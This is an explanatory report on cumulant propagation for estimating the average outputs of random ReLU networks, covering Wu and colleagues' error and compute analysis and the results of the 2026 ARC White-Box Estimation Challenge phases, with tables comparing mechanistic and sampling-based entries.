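Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to each result separately. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has L hidden layers of width n, meaning that each has n neurons. The weights and inputs are independent normal random numbers, with variance 2/n for the weights and 1 for the inputs. The task is to estimate the average output of one given network over all inputs. The average over all networks is zero by symmetry.

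Cumulant propagation describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness and three-way dependence. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. Each neuron in a wide layer adds up many randomly weighted values, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian. Its higher cumulants are therefore small, and the algorithm can stop at some maximum order K.

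With K = 2, it works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Pass the means and covariances through the weight matrix W. If the means are μ and the covariance matrix is Σ, the new ones are Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat each neuron's value as Gaussian and calculate its mean and variance after the activation function.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of neurons by cᵢcⱼ. For ReLU, cᵢ is the probability that neuron i is positive. If two neurons are each positive half the time, their covariance falls to a quarter of its previous value.
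5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix, and return the means.

No input ever goes through the network. The method is therefore white-box and free of sampling, but the weights are untrained.

The idea is older than ARC. Wu and colleagues trace it to formulas that Frey and Hinton published in 1999 for the mean and variance after an activation function. Other researchers later added covariances, and ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022. The new work extends it to any order for wide networks and shows how large the errors are.

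The error analysis also changed the algorithm. For two neurons i and j, the covariance after the activation function is a series:

a₁ Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ] + a₂ Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]² + a₃ Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]³ + …

Here Z is a neuron's value before the activation function, and the a's depend on that function and on the two neurons' means and variances. The covariance of two different neurons is about 1/√n, so the later terms are small and step 4 keeps only the first. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the later terms matter and step 3 calculates variances separately. For a standard normal value passed through ReLU, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. At higher orders, the algorithm also separately calculates every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one number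 that summarises the cumulants of the next order.

When Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm without these two changes, its error no longer shrank as width increased, and it could no longer compete with sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center, its researchers discovered these details only because their goal was to outperform sampling.

### A small example

A two-neuron example shows what a Gaussian approximation misses. Let h₁ and h₂ be the ReLUs of two independent standard normal inputs, and let the output be ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

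Each h has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. The ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 has an average of 0.399 times its standard deviation, so the estimate with K = 2 is

0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

The exact average is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The output has a variance of 0.261, and the estimate has a squared error of 0.00224. Their ratio is 117, so averaging the output of this tiny network over 117 random inputs would be just as accurate.

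The means and covariances are correct here, so the error comes from the shape of the distribution. Both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, and h₁ − h₂ is then exactly zero, whereas a Gaussian almost never is. The difference therefore also takes extreme values more often than a Gaussian with the same variance. The third cumulant is zero because the distribution is symmetric, so this departure from a Gaussian first appears in the fourth. Adding the fourth cumulant's first correction lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is as accurate as about 276 samples. The remaining error comes from higher-order cumulants.

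The problem is much smaller in wide networks. If 256 such neurons fed into the output, half with a plus sign and half with a minus, the Gaussian estimate would be only about 0.04% too high. Deeper layers are harder because their neurons depend on one another.

### Costs and proofs

Tracking more cumulants reduces the error, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries in its covariance matrix, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many of these are duplicates. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order table when it is third-order or above. This version, which they call factorized, gives the same answer with about n times less computation, but the computation it needs grows faster with depth.

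The table shows how error and compute scale with the width n and the number of hidden layers L, leaving out constants. The errors assume a fixed L.

| Highest order K | Squared error | Operations, basic version | Operations, factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n²L | same as basic |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³L | same as basic |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴L | n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵L | n⁴L² |

The constants in the operation counts are not small; at the third order, for example, the factorized version's leading term is 30n³L². Going by the two largest terms in the paper's operation counts, the factorized version needs about a fifth as many operations as the basic one at width 256 with four hidden layers, but it needs more than the basic one in a deep enough network.

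Wu and colleagues proved two results about average error over random weights as the width n grows. The basic version matches sampling, up to a constant factor, for any tolerance that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The factorized version beats sampling by a factor of n when the squared error must be about 1/n² or smaller. For a width of 1,000 and a squared error of one in a million, sampling needs a million runs of about a million operations each, or 10¹² in total. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 needs about 10⁹, leaving out constants.

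Both proofs assume a fixed number of layers and a polynomial activation function. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the proofs do not cover the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work. The proofs also give no guarantee at any particular width. They do not show what happens when a developer has a finished network, whose width is fixed, and wants ever greater accuracy.

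### How large the advantage is

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each setting, the researchers drew five random networks and estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples. They compared the methods' squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was about 10 to 100, and the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. At low widths the algorithms did poorly, and raising K sometimes made them worse. Results were similar for networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

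Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Cumulant propagation is still at least 100 times better with two hidden layers, but its lead could be much smaller with four.

Cumulant propagation's main weakness is depth. The researchers conjecture that its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. If K = 3, doubling the number of layers multiplies the squared error of cumulant propagation by eight. The factorized version also needs four times as much computation, while sampling needs only twice as much. The advantage over sampling should therefore shrink by a factor of about 16, which fits the drop between two and four layers. Widening the network restores the advantage, but a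 developer can't widen a finished network. An entrant in a 2026 estimation contest later found that the method lost to sampling at width 256 and depth 32.

The advantage also depends on counting operations instead of time. On the same hardware, the algorithms still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that they are often slower than sampling for the same accuracy. A small share of the operations, written in ordinary Python, takes up most of the time. The program also calculates many duplicate cumulants, which the researchers left out of their counts. In the basic version with K = 4, they counted only about a sixth of the operations the program performed in the main matrix step. Leaving out the duplicates is reasonable for judging the algorithm, since better code could avoid them, but nobody has written that code yet. Correcting for a factor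 of six would matter for a lead of 10 but would not overturn a lead of 1,000.

### Rare events and training

The same paper includes a test on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 with a threshold that gives 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input is above 3. They ran the factorized version with K = 3, which took about as many operations as 5,695 samples.

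With that many samples, ordinary sampling is worse than answering "zero" for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need over six million runs to be that accurate. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every baseline down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million. Below that, none of the methods did much better than answering "zero".

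Two baselines show where the improvement came from. One estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and fitted a bell curve, much like Gaussian Logit Difference in the 2024 experiment. It did better than answering "zero", but most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better still. Cumulant propagation did best because it calculated the third cumulants more accurately than sampling did.

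However, Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with importance sampling, which had won ARC's own 2024 comparison. They showed that cumulant propagation beats ordinary sampling and simple extrapolation on rare events in random networks, but not whether it beats the strongest known baseline. These events are rare because they require many small contributions to add up to an unusually large value, which the low-order cumulants describe well. A trained model with a hidden trigger could instead fail for a very specific reason that has almost no effect on those cumulants.

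The researchers also used their estimates, which change smoothly with the weights, for training. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, each with four hidden layers. To estimate the average squared difference between the two outputs, they treated the pair as one larger network that receives each input twice. They compared this with ordinary training on 36 random inputs per step, which took about the same number of operations.

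The student learned, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, training makes the student's weights less random, and the method is reliable only for random weights. Second, estimates from fresh samples are too high on some steps and too low on others, so their errors partly cancel over a training run. Cumulant propagation makes no random errors, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step. The experiment did not include a rare dangerous event, which is the case ARC has in mind for this kind of training.

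### Why random weights matter so much

The method works because higher-order cumulants are small in a wide random network. Training can make particular ones large, and an algorithm that stops at the third or fourth order would miss them. ARC suspects that the estimator would need advice, updated at each training step, about which higher-order cumulants to track, but it has not shown how to produce that advice. For two-layer networks with a trained second layer, ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work and is developing a different approach.

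Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has the record of how training produced the weights. For instance, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play. They acknowledge that this is a bold claim, and the evidence so far is only for untrained networks.

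Another obstacle is that the main theorems and experiments use independent Gaussian inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly. Cumulant propagation can start from other distributions if their cumulants are available, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that people send to a language model. Developers have only examples of that text, and Wu and colleagues list estimation from examples as an open problem.

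## Deep, narrow networks in the 2026 estimation contest

Cumulant propagation gets worse as networks get deeper, so in May 2026 ARC launched a contest asking outsiders for better methods. It runs the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants write programs that use a limited amount of computation to estimate the average outputs of random networks. In Phase 1, which opened in June and had closed by mid-August, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best known methods were variations on sampling.

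ARC let contestants use any method, including ordinary sampling, because it wants whichever works best. It also said it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, avoiding black-box sampling entirely. A few months of entries can't refute a claim about the best possible algorithms, but they do show how ARC's methods compare with those that about 300 competitors found.

### The task and the score

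Each program receives the weights of a network and estimates every neuron's average value over independent standard normal inputs. Only the 256 averages in the last layer count towards the ranking. The networks have ReLU activations and random Gaussian weights, like those Wu and colleagues studied. AIcrowd computes its reference answers by running each network on a very large number of random inputs.

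According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), a program could use up to 272 billion arithmetic operations per network. One run through the network takes about 4.2 million, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs. The reference answers took about 15,000 times that budget. The software library flopscope counts the operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its answer with zeros.

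The score for each network is

squared error × max(0.1, operations used / budget),

and lower is better. The floor was 0.1 in Phase 1, down from 0.5 in an earlier version of the rules. A program therefore gains nothing by using less than 10% of the budget.

With ordinary sampling, doubling the number of runs halves the squared error but doubles the computation, so the score stays the same. On the public test networks, the score is about 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ whether a contestant uses a tenth of the budget or all of it. A sampler can improve on this only by reducing the error for a given number of runs or by using less computation per run.

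AIcrowd tested each program on 50 networks with public results and 50 with private ones. The prizes depend instead on a re-run with freshly generated networks, according to an organiser in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026). Phase 1 offered $40,000 for the three best scores and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC said in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that, for the smaller prize, it was most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling or fine-tuned constants. Most of the prize money was therefore for low scores achieved by any method, which may have encouraged entrants to work on sampling.

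### A fixed set of 66,048 directions

The organisers wrote in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The leading published design uses the fact that the networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The average output over Gaussian inputs therefore equals the average input length, which has an exact formula, times the average output over inputs of length 1. The design only has to estimate the second average.

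Random directions leave gaps and clusters, which a well-chosen set can avoid. In two dimensions, for example, the average of x⁴ over all directions is 3/8. The four directions along the axes give 1/2, but adding the four diagonals gives (1 + 1 + 4 × 1/4)/8 = 3/8, the exact average. This works because each diagonal lies halfway between two axes, so the two sets of perpendicular directions are as far apart as possible.

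In 256 dimensions there are 129 such sets. The Kerdock code, a construction from coding theory, supplies 128 of them, and the coordinate axes form the last one. Each set has 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites, which makes 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions. The average over these directions is exact for any polynomial of degree 5 or less. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so some error remains.

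skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ with this design, which is 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Lower error accounts for a factor of about 2.7, since the squared error is 2.42 × 10⁻⁷. The rest comes from cheaper arithmetic. The program multiplies matrices with a version of Strassen's algorithm, which replaces eight block multiplications with seven and can be applied repeatedly. Five rounds nearly halve the number of multiplications. On 100 development networks, this change alone improved the score by a factor of 1.54 and left the error almost unchanged.

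Other entrants arrived at the same directions. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) catalogued the published methods and counted four complete versions of the set. Team Puffi, which produced one of them, found that random Gaussian inputs gave 2.9 times the squared error of the full set, and that a standard quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, with each point paired with its opposite, gave 1.7 times. Another entrant, kaileh57, published a computer-checked proof that, for infinitely wide networks, no fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights can improve on this design's error measure by more than about 0.02%.

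Any large further gain therefore has to come from arithmetic that takes less compute or from adapting to the particular network. The design's directions don't depend on the weights. The method is deterministic, but it involves running the network and relies on the untested directions behaving like the tested ones. Under ARC's stricter working rule, that makes it a form of sampling, not a mechanistic estimate.

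### Why propagation failed at 32 layers

Entries that avoided sampling did much worse. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (keenanpepper, 2026) used 500,000 random networks to train a program that passes summary statistics from layer to layer. The program scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶, three times worse than ordinary sampling, and keenanpepper concluded that sampling is still better at this width and depth. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) started with an analytic estimator, found it no more accurate than the example that came with the contest software, and switched to a sampler that scored 23 times better.

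The main problem is that errors accumulate across layers. In measurements by hyojun_kwon (2026), reported in *Phase 1 write-up*, a small error in one layer's calculated mean passed to the next layer at almost exactly the same size. Each layer also adds an error of its own, and nothing in the calculation corrects these errors over the 32 layers.

Making one layer's formula more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the estimate for the whole network. hyojun_kwon trained a formula that was 40% more accurate for one step, but its error grew by 12,000% when it was applied layer after layer. jamesrahenry found that errors from different layers partly cancel, so correcting one can leave others uncancelled. The crude Gaussian approximation can be applied through many layers because it is stable, even though it is not very accurate.

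hyojun_kwon also ran ARC's own cumulant propagation program at width 256 and four depths. The table shows how many times smaller the third-order method's error was than the second-order method's. It does not compare either with sampling.

| Hidden layers | Gain from third order over second |
|---|---|
| 4 | 46× |
| 8 | 55× |
| 16 | 8× |
| 32 | 1.3× |

Each doubling of depth multiplied the third-order error by 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8, while Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth implies a factor of 8 each time. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* (2026) introduced a new mechanistic estimator, and the team's tests also fit the conjecture fairly well. In the census, squared error grew as depth to the power 2.69 for the third order and 4.13 for the fourth, compared with the conjectured 3 and 4. The failure at depth 32 was therefore roughly what ARC's analysis implied, although hyojun_kwon's last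 figure is worse than the conjecture predicts.

The size of the third-order method's remaining advantage is less certain. Another entrant, pscamillo, found that multiplying the second-order estimate by 0.992 cut its squared error about threefold and made it as accurate as the third-order method. This implies that the third-order method still reduces the second-order method's squared error by a factor of about three at depth 32, not 1.3. The multiplication adds almost no computation, while the third-order method took about 500 times as much as the second-order method. Nobody has derived the 0.992 constant from theory.

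Team Puffi made the most direct comparison, on 30 new random networks. At depth 32, the third-order method's squared error was about 35 times that of the fixed directions, and the fourth-order method's was about 15 times. Neither method fits within the contest's budget. keenanpepper estimated that tracking all the third-order cumulants would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole budget. The fourth-order method takes around 100 times the budget, and hyojun_kwon could not run it at depth 32 even with 122 GB of memory.

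Team Puffi's own estimator keeps the third-order calculation but replaces the huge fourth-order table with at most four patterns, which it recalculates at each layer using fitted coefficients. It used about half the budget and had half the error of the full fourth-order method. It scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, and its error was still about eight times that of the fixed directions. But it is the clearest sign in Phase 1 that mechanistic methods can be improved, because compressing the fourth-order information gave a more accurate estimate than tracking all of it.

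Some entrants also measured how well propagation would do without errors along the way. The entrant trim_qewas supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real program would have, and scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, nearly three times better than skye_nygaard. Supplying each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants as well improved the score to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 19 times better than skye_nygaard's. So the final step from cumulants to an average output can be very accurate, but nobody has managed to calculate sufficiently accurate cumulants through 32 layers.

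### Parity with a small budget

keenanpepper asked whether width or depth was responsible for the failure. In a reply, jamesrahenry compared second-order propagation with ordinary sampling at seven depths and five widths, giving both methods the same number of operations. Part of the results are below. A number under 1 means that propagation had the smaller squared error.

| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
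|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

Both width and depth matter. The methods are about equally good at width 256 and depth 32, the Phase 1 shape, where the ratio is 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). The figures are medians because a few networks have much larger errors than the rest. The deepest rows use 48 networks per cell and are somewhat noisy.

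This seems to contradict the census, in which one entrant found a second-order method "340×" worse than sampling with a matching budget. The difference comes mostly from how many runs the sampler gets. A second-order calculation at this width takes as much compute as 512 runs, or about 0.8% of the contest budget, so the sampler in the grid gets only that many. With the full budget it gets about 65,000, which reduces its squared error by a factor of 127. The fixed directions reduce it by a further factor of 2.7, for a total of about 340. The census does not list which sampler that entrant used, but these two factors would account for the gap.

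The scoring floor also hurts propagation. A second-order calculation uses 0.8% of the budget but is scored as if it used 10%, which is enough for nearly 6,500 sampling runs. It matches sampling at 512 runs, so in the contest it falls behind by a factor of about 13. jamesrahenry argued that the floor couldn't change which method wins, because a sampler can always use fewer runs. But second-order propagation cannot use the extra computation counted against it.

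For networks of this shape, second-order propagation is competitive when a rough answer is enough. It can't practically be made more accurate, because the next order exceeds the budget and adds little accuracy at this depth, whereas sampling keeps improving with more runs.

### Where analysis helped samplers

Several of the better entries used propagation to improve a sampler. One method is a control variate, which uses a quantity with a known average to estimate how unrepresentative a sample is. Suppose a program runs 10,000 random inputs and also calculates the expected average activation at layer 6. If the sample's average there is higher than the calculated one, its final outputs are probably off too. The program estimates the resulting error at the last layer and subtracts it.

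The choice of layer involves a trade-off. hyojun_kwon found that layer 1 gives a gain of only about 1.2, because its exact averages are little help in predicting the output 31 layers later. The second-to-last layer would give a gain of 110 if its true averages were known, but the calculated averages are too far from the true ones, and using them is worse than ordinary sampling. Layers 5 to 8 gave a gain of 2.4. In *Phase 1 Write Up* (2026), the entrant mliston placed the control at layer 22 and subtracted only 60% of the predicted effect.

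Controls add less when the sampler is already good. According to the census, one entrant measured a gain of 1.42 from controls with random inputs and 1.04 with quasi-Monte Carlo inputs. Team Puffi added a control at layer 9 to the fixed directions and cut the squared error by 17.6%, with a confidence interval from 7.8% to 26.3%. The team used this control in the entry that got its best score, 9.1 × 10⁻⁸.

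Team SOX used analysis to decide where sampling was needed. Its program first makes a quick estimate of the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input to the ReLU. If the mean is more than three standard deviations below zero, the program treats the neuron's output as zero. If the mean is more than three standard deviations above zero, the program treats the neuron as linear, because the ReLU almost never changes its value. The program then samples mainly for the remaining neurons. Several later entrants adopted the idea.

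The table compares the published entries on the public networks. Squared errors and scores are in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Entry | Samples or fixed inputs? | Squared error | Score | Compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, full budget | Yes | 6.47 | 6.47 | – |
| Team Puffi, directions and control | Yes | 1.89 | 0.91 | 7.1 times better |
| mliston | Yes | 12.2 | 1.33 | 4.9 times better |
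| skye_nygaard | Yes | 2.42 | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| Team SOX | Yes | 2.18 | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| hyojun_kwon | Yes | 25.7 | 2.90 | 2.2 times better |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | No | 26.6 | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |
| keenanpepper | No | 150 | 19.5 | 3.0 times worse |

Entrants may be able to gain much more from the weights. The entrant andrei_bulzan tried counting the 129 sets of directions unequally, in proportions that differed for each network. Proportions chosen using the true answers reduced the squared error about 5.5-fold, even on outputs not used to choose them. Proportions based on information available to a real program removed only about 1% of the error. A method that worked out the right proportions from the weights would be a large advance, but it would still run the network on thousands of inputs.

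### How reliable the results are

The scores come from AIcrowd's grader, but most of the explanations come from the entrants, who relied heavily on language models, which ARC encouraged. hyojun_kwon wrote that Claude had proposed and run experiments, written the code and drafted the documents under human direction. skye_nygaard warned that help from language models "is not independent verification" and said the explanation of the method came from reading code that a model had largely written. A language model also did part of the work on the census. The census figures for how propagation fails deserve some confidence mainly because several entrants reached similar conclusions with separate programs.

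The published entries are also a selective sample. One entrant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public description. Entrants competing for the score prizes had good reason to keep their methods secret. jamesrahenry, who finished 133rd of 311, makes the same point about his own account of the contest.

For much of Phase 1, the top two entries scored about 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, far better than any published method could explain. Both disappeared when the organisers rescored the public leaderboard in August, and one of the entrants returned with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. The new leader, ednacob, has a score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about five times better than Team Puffi's, and had not published a method when jamesrahenry updated the census. hyojun_kwon reports that many leading entries were fitted to the 50 public networks,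 so jamesrahenry is premature in treating ednacob's score as proof that a much better method exists. Without a description or a private result, ednacob's entry is not evidence for either sampling or mechanistic estimation.

The public networks were also unusually easy. keenanpepper drew 20,000 random sets from the larger collection of test networks, and only 0.19% were at least as easy as the public set. This affects the scores more than it affects comparisons between methods on the same networks, but methods could still rank differently on harder networks. mliston found an error in the operation counts, which gave one operation about half the weight it should have had. They reported the error and disclosed that their own best public score had relied on it.

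The re-run on fresh networks should settle some of this, particularly whether the undocumented leaders' methods work on networks they hadn't seen. It is unlikely to help the published sampling-free entries, since Team Puffi's was already about eight times less accurate than the fixed directions on fresh networks. When AIcrowd announced Phase 2, it said the Phase 1 re-evaluations were still in progress and that it would report the prizes once they were decided. It does not appear to have published the re-evaluation results or the prizes by early October 2026.

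## Wider, shallower networks in the contest's second phase

For Phase 2, which AIcrowd announced in late August 2026, the organisers replaced the Phase 1 networks with ones 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd wrote that the organisers chose this shape to make "cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". On these networks, the best-documented propagation method scores about 200 times better than ordinary sampling.

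There are no final results yet. AIcrowd set the submission deadline at 17 October 2026, and a contestant on its forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November. The organisers have tentatively scheduled a workshop for 11–12 December. The leaderboard figures below date from 10 September unless stated otherwise. They come from public test networks, not from the final re-run on new networks.

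### What the change of shape affects

The ratio of depth to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. If Wu and colleagues' (L/n)ᴷ conjecture holds, the third-order method's squared error should be about 512 times smaller than in Phase 1.

Ordinary sampling gets almost the same number of runs as before. One run now takes about 34 million operations, so the budget of 2.2 trillion allows 65,536 runs. But the new width hurts the best sampling design from Phase 1, the fixed set of directions, because the complete set in 1,024 dimensions has 513 × 1,024 × 2 directions. That is about 1.05 million, or 16 times as many as the budget allows. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 write-up, rejects a partial version because about a tenth of the budget would cover only six of the 513 smaller sets that make up the complete one.

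The change also made propagation require more computation. The third-order method's computation grows as n³L², which is 16 times larger than in Phase 1, while the budget is only eight times larger. By ARC's published operation count, the method would need 3.7 times the budget.

A win on these networks is therefore little evidence that propagation can handle depth, its main weakness. The organisers picked this shape after seeing sampling win on a different one, and the Phase 1 results at depth 32 still hold. The direction of the result was also predictable from jamesrahenry's earlier measurements at the same width and depth, where second-order propagation had 0.12 times the squared error of sampling for the same number of operations.

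Any shape would have favored some methods over others, though. The example AIcrowd gave in June, 8 layers of 256 neurons, would also have suited propagation better than the 32 layers of Phase 1. And the change of shape cannot explain why one propagation program does far better than another on the same networks.

The new rules make the scores somewhat more trustworthy. In Phase 1, contestants could do calculations outside the operation-counting software, which were counted by running time instead. Phase 2 bans this and allows only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. Teams can make 10 submissions a day, down from 50, which gives them fewer chances to fit a program to the public networks.

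### Third-order propagation within the budget

*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes a program that calculates third-order cumulants using about a quarter of the budget. Claude wrote all of the code and the research log, while the entrant chose what to try, ran the experiments and read the results.

The entrant started with the second-order method from the contest's starter kit. Its squared error was 3.93 × 10⁻⁶, which was multiplied by the scoring floor of 10% of the budget to give a score of 3.93 × 10⁻⁷. Adding third-order cumulants was the obvious next step, but a full table of them would have over a billion entries at this width.

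The program never builds that table. Each ReLU layer makes the distribution less Gaussian, and the program stores the layer's contribution as a few matrices that together determine its part of the table. 504aldo calls each contribution a source. The program carries every source through all the later layers by multiplying its matrices by the weights. There are up to 15 sources at once, and the number of source-and-layer combinations is

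1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120.

Multiplying two matrices of this size takes about 2.1 billion operations, so the budget covers 1,024 such multiplications. 504aldo began with a simplified selection of terms from ARC's reference code, which needed about seven multiplications per combination. Rearranging the algebra reduced this to four without changing the answer, and total compute fell from 83% of the budget to 50%.

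This works because the next ReLU calculation uses only a small part of the third-order table. It needs each neuron's own third cumulant and, for each pair of neurons, the cumulant in which one appears twice and the other once. That is about a million numbers instead of a billion. They have to be accurate, however. If their typical relative error is ε, 504aldo estimates that the squared error of the final answer rises by about

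4.2 × 10⁻⁶ × ε².

At ε = 2.2%, the increase is 2 × 10⁻⁹, or about a tenth of the program's final squared error.

### A cheap rule for the fourth order

Third-order propagation reduced the squared error to 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, 88 times lower than the starter kit's. Tracking fourth-order information as well would have taken at least 95% of the budget. 504aldo examined that fuller calculation on test networks and found a simple pattern. In each layer,

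Gᵢⱼ ≈ λCᵢⱼ for two different neurons i and j,

where C is the covariance, G is a matrix that summarises the fourth-order information the program needs, and λ is one number for the whole layer. The program already has the covariances, so it gets most of G almost for free. It still has to calculate the diagonal of G properly, because using a similar shortcut there makes the error 15 times worse.

In 504aldo's own tests, the squared error was 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ without the off-diagonal fourth-order information, 2.23 × 10⁻⁸ with the rule and 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ with the full calculation. The rule therefore gave about 91% of the full calculation's improvement.

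Nobody has explained why the pattern holds. Another team looked for it in their own program and found an R² of 0.998 in the first layer but only 0.05 in the fifteenth, where an R² of 1 means that two quantities are exactly proportional. 504aldo replied that the team had measured a different part of the fourth-order cumulants, but admitted that the write-up had confused fits made before and after the ReLU. For the quantity that the program now uses, 504aldo reports an R² of about 0.5 at the first layer and nearly 0.99 at the deep ones. The rule also halved the error on the contest's own networks, which is better evidence for it than these fits.

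The table shows how the score improved. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Squared error (× 10⁻⁸) | Share of budget | Score (× 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order starter kit | 393 | 2.4%, scored as 10% | 393 |
| Third-order sources | 4.46 | 49.9% | 22.2 |
| Fourth-order rule | 2.26 | 49.2% | 11.1 |
| Third-order feedback into new sources | 2.08 | 50.9% | 10.6 |
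| Less work in the last layer | 2.08 | 47.8% | 9.95 |
| Compression of older sources | 2.15 | 36.7% | 7.90 |
| λ adjusted to each network | 2.13 | 36.7% | 7.80 |
| Faster matrix multiplication | 2.13 | 25.3% | 5.40 |

After the first few versions, almost all of the improvement came from reducing computation. The largest method-specific saving came from compressing older sources. As a source passes through more layers, most of its content ends up in fewer directions. After four layers the program represents all the older sources with 384 shared directions instead of 1,024, and after seven layers it uses 224. Accuracy falls quickly with much fewer directions than this. With 256 after four layers, the squared error rose by 22%.

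The last saving came mostly from Strassen's algorithm, which some Phase 1 samplers had also used. 504aldo asked whether the rules allowed it, and the sponsor confirmed on 11 September that they did.

### How large the lead over sampling is

504aldo estimates that pure sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, 222 times worse than the program's 5.40 × 10⁻⁹. The program is about as accurate as running the network on 3.7 million random inputs, and takes as much computation as running it on 16,600.

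The sampling figure comes from one entrant, who does not give separate scores for the refinements that worked in Phase 1. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* reports a similar figure, 1.07 × 10⁻⁶, for a somewhat better sampler. That sampler used only about 7% of the budget but was scored as if it had used 10%, the floor. With more runs, it would have scored about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, and 504aldo's program would have beaten it by a factor of about 140. Strassen's algorithm would also help a sampler. Without Strassen's algorithm, 504aldo's program scored 7.80 × 10⁻⁹, about 150 times better than the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ sampling figure.

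The result holds despite these corrections. The best published sampler in Phase 1 improved on ordinary sampling about sevenfold. A Phase 2 sampler with the same improvement would score about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, still 31 times worse than 504aldo's program. That program is a large advance for mechanistic estimation over Phase 1, when the best published sampling-free entry was 2.6 times worse than ordinary sampling.

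The improvement over the starter kit is smaller than the 73-fold drop in score suggests. The starter kit's method used only 2.4% of the budget, but the scoring floor counted this as 10%. The squared error fell 185-fold with about 11 times as much computation, so without the floor the score would have improved about 17-fold.

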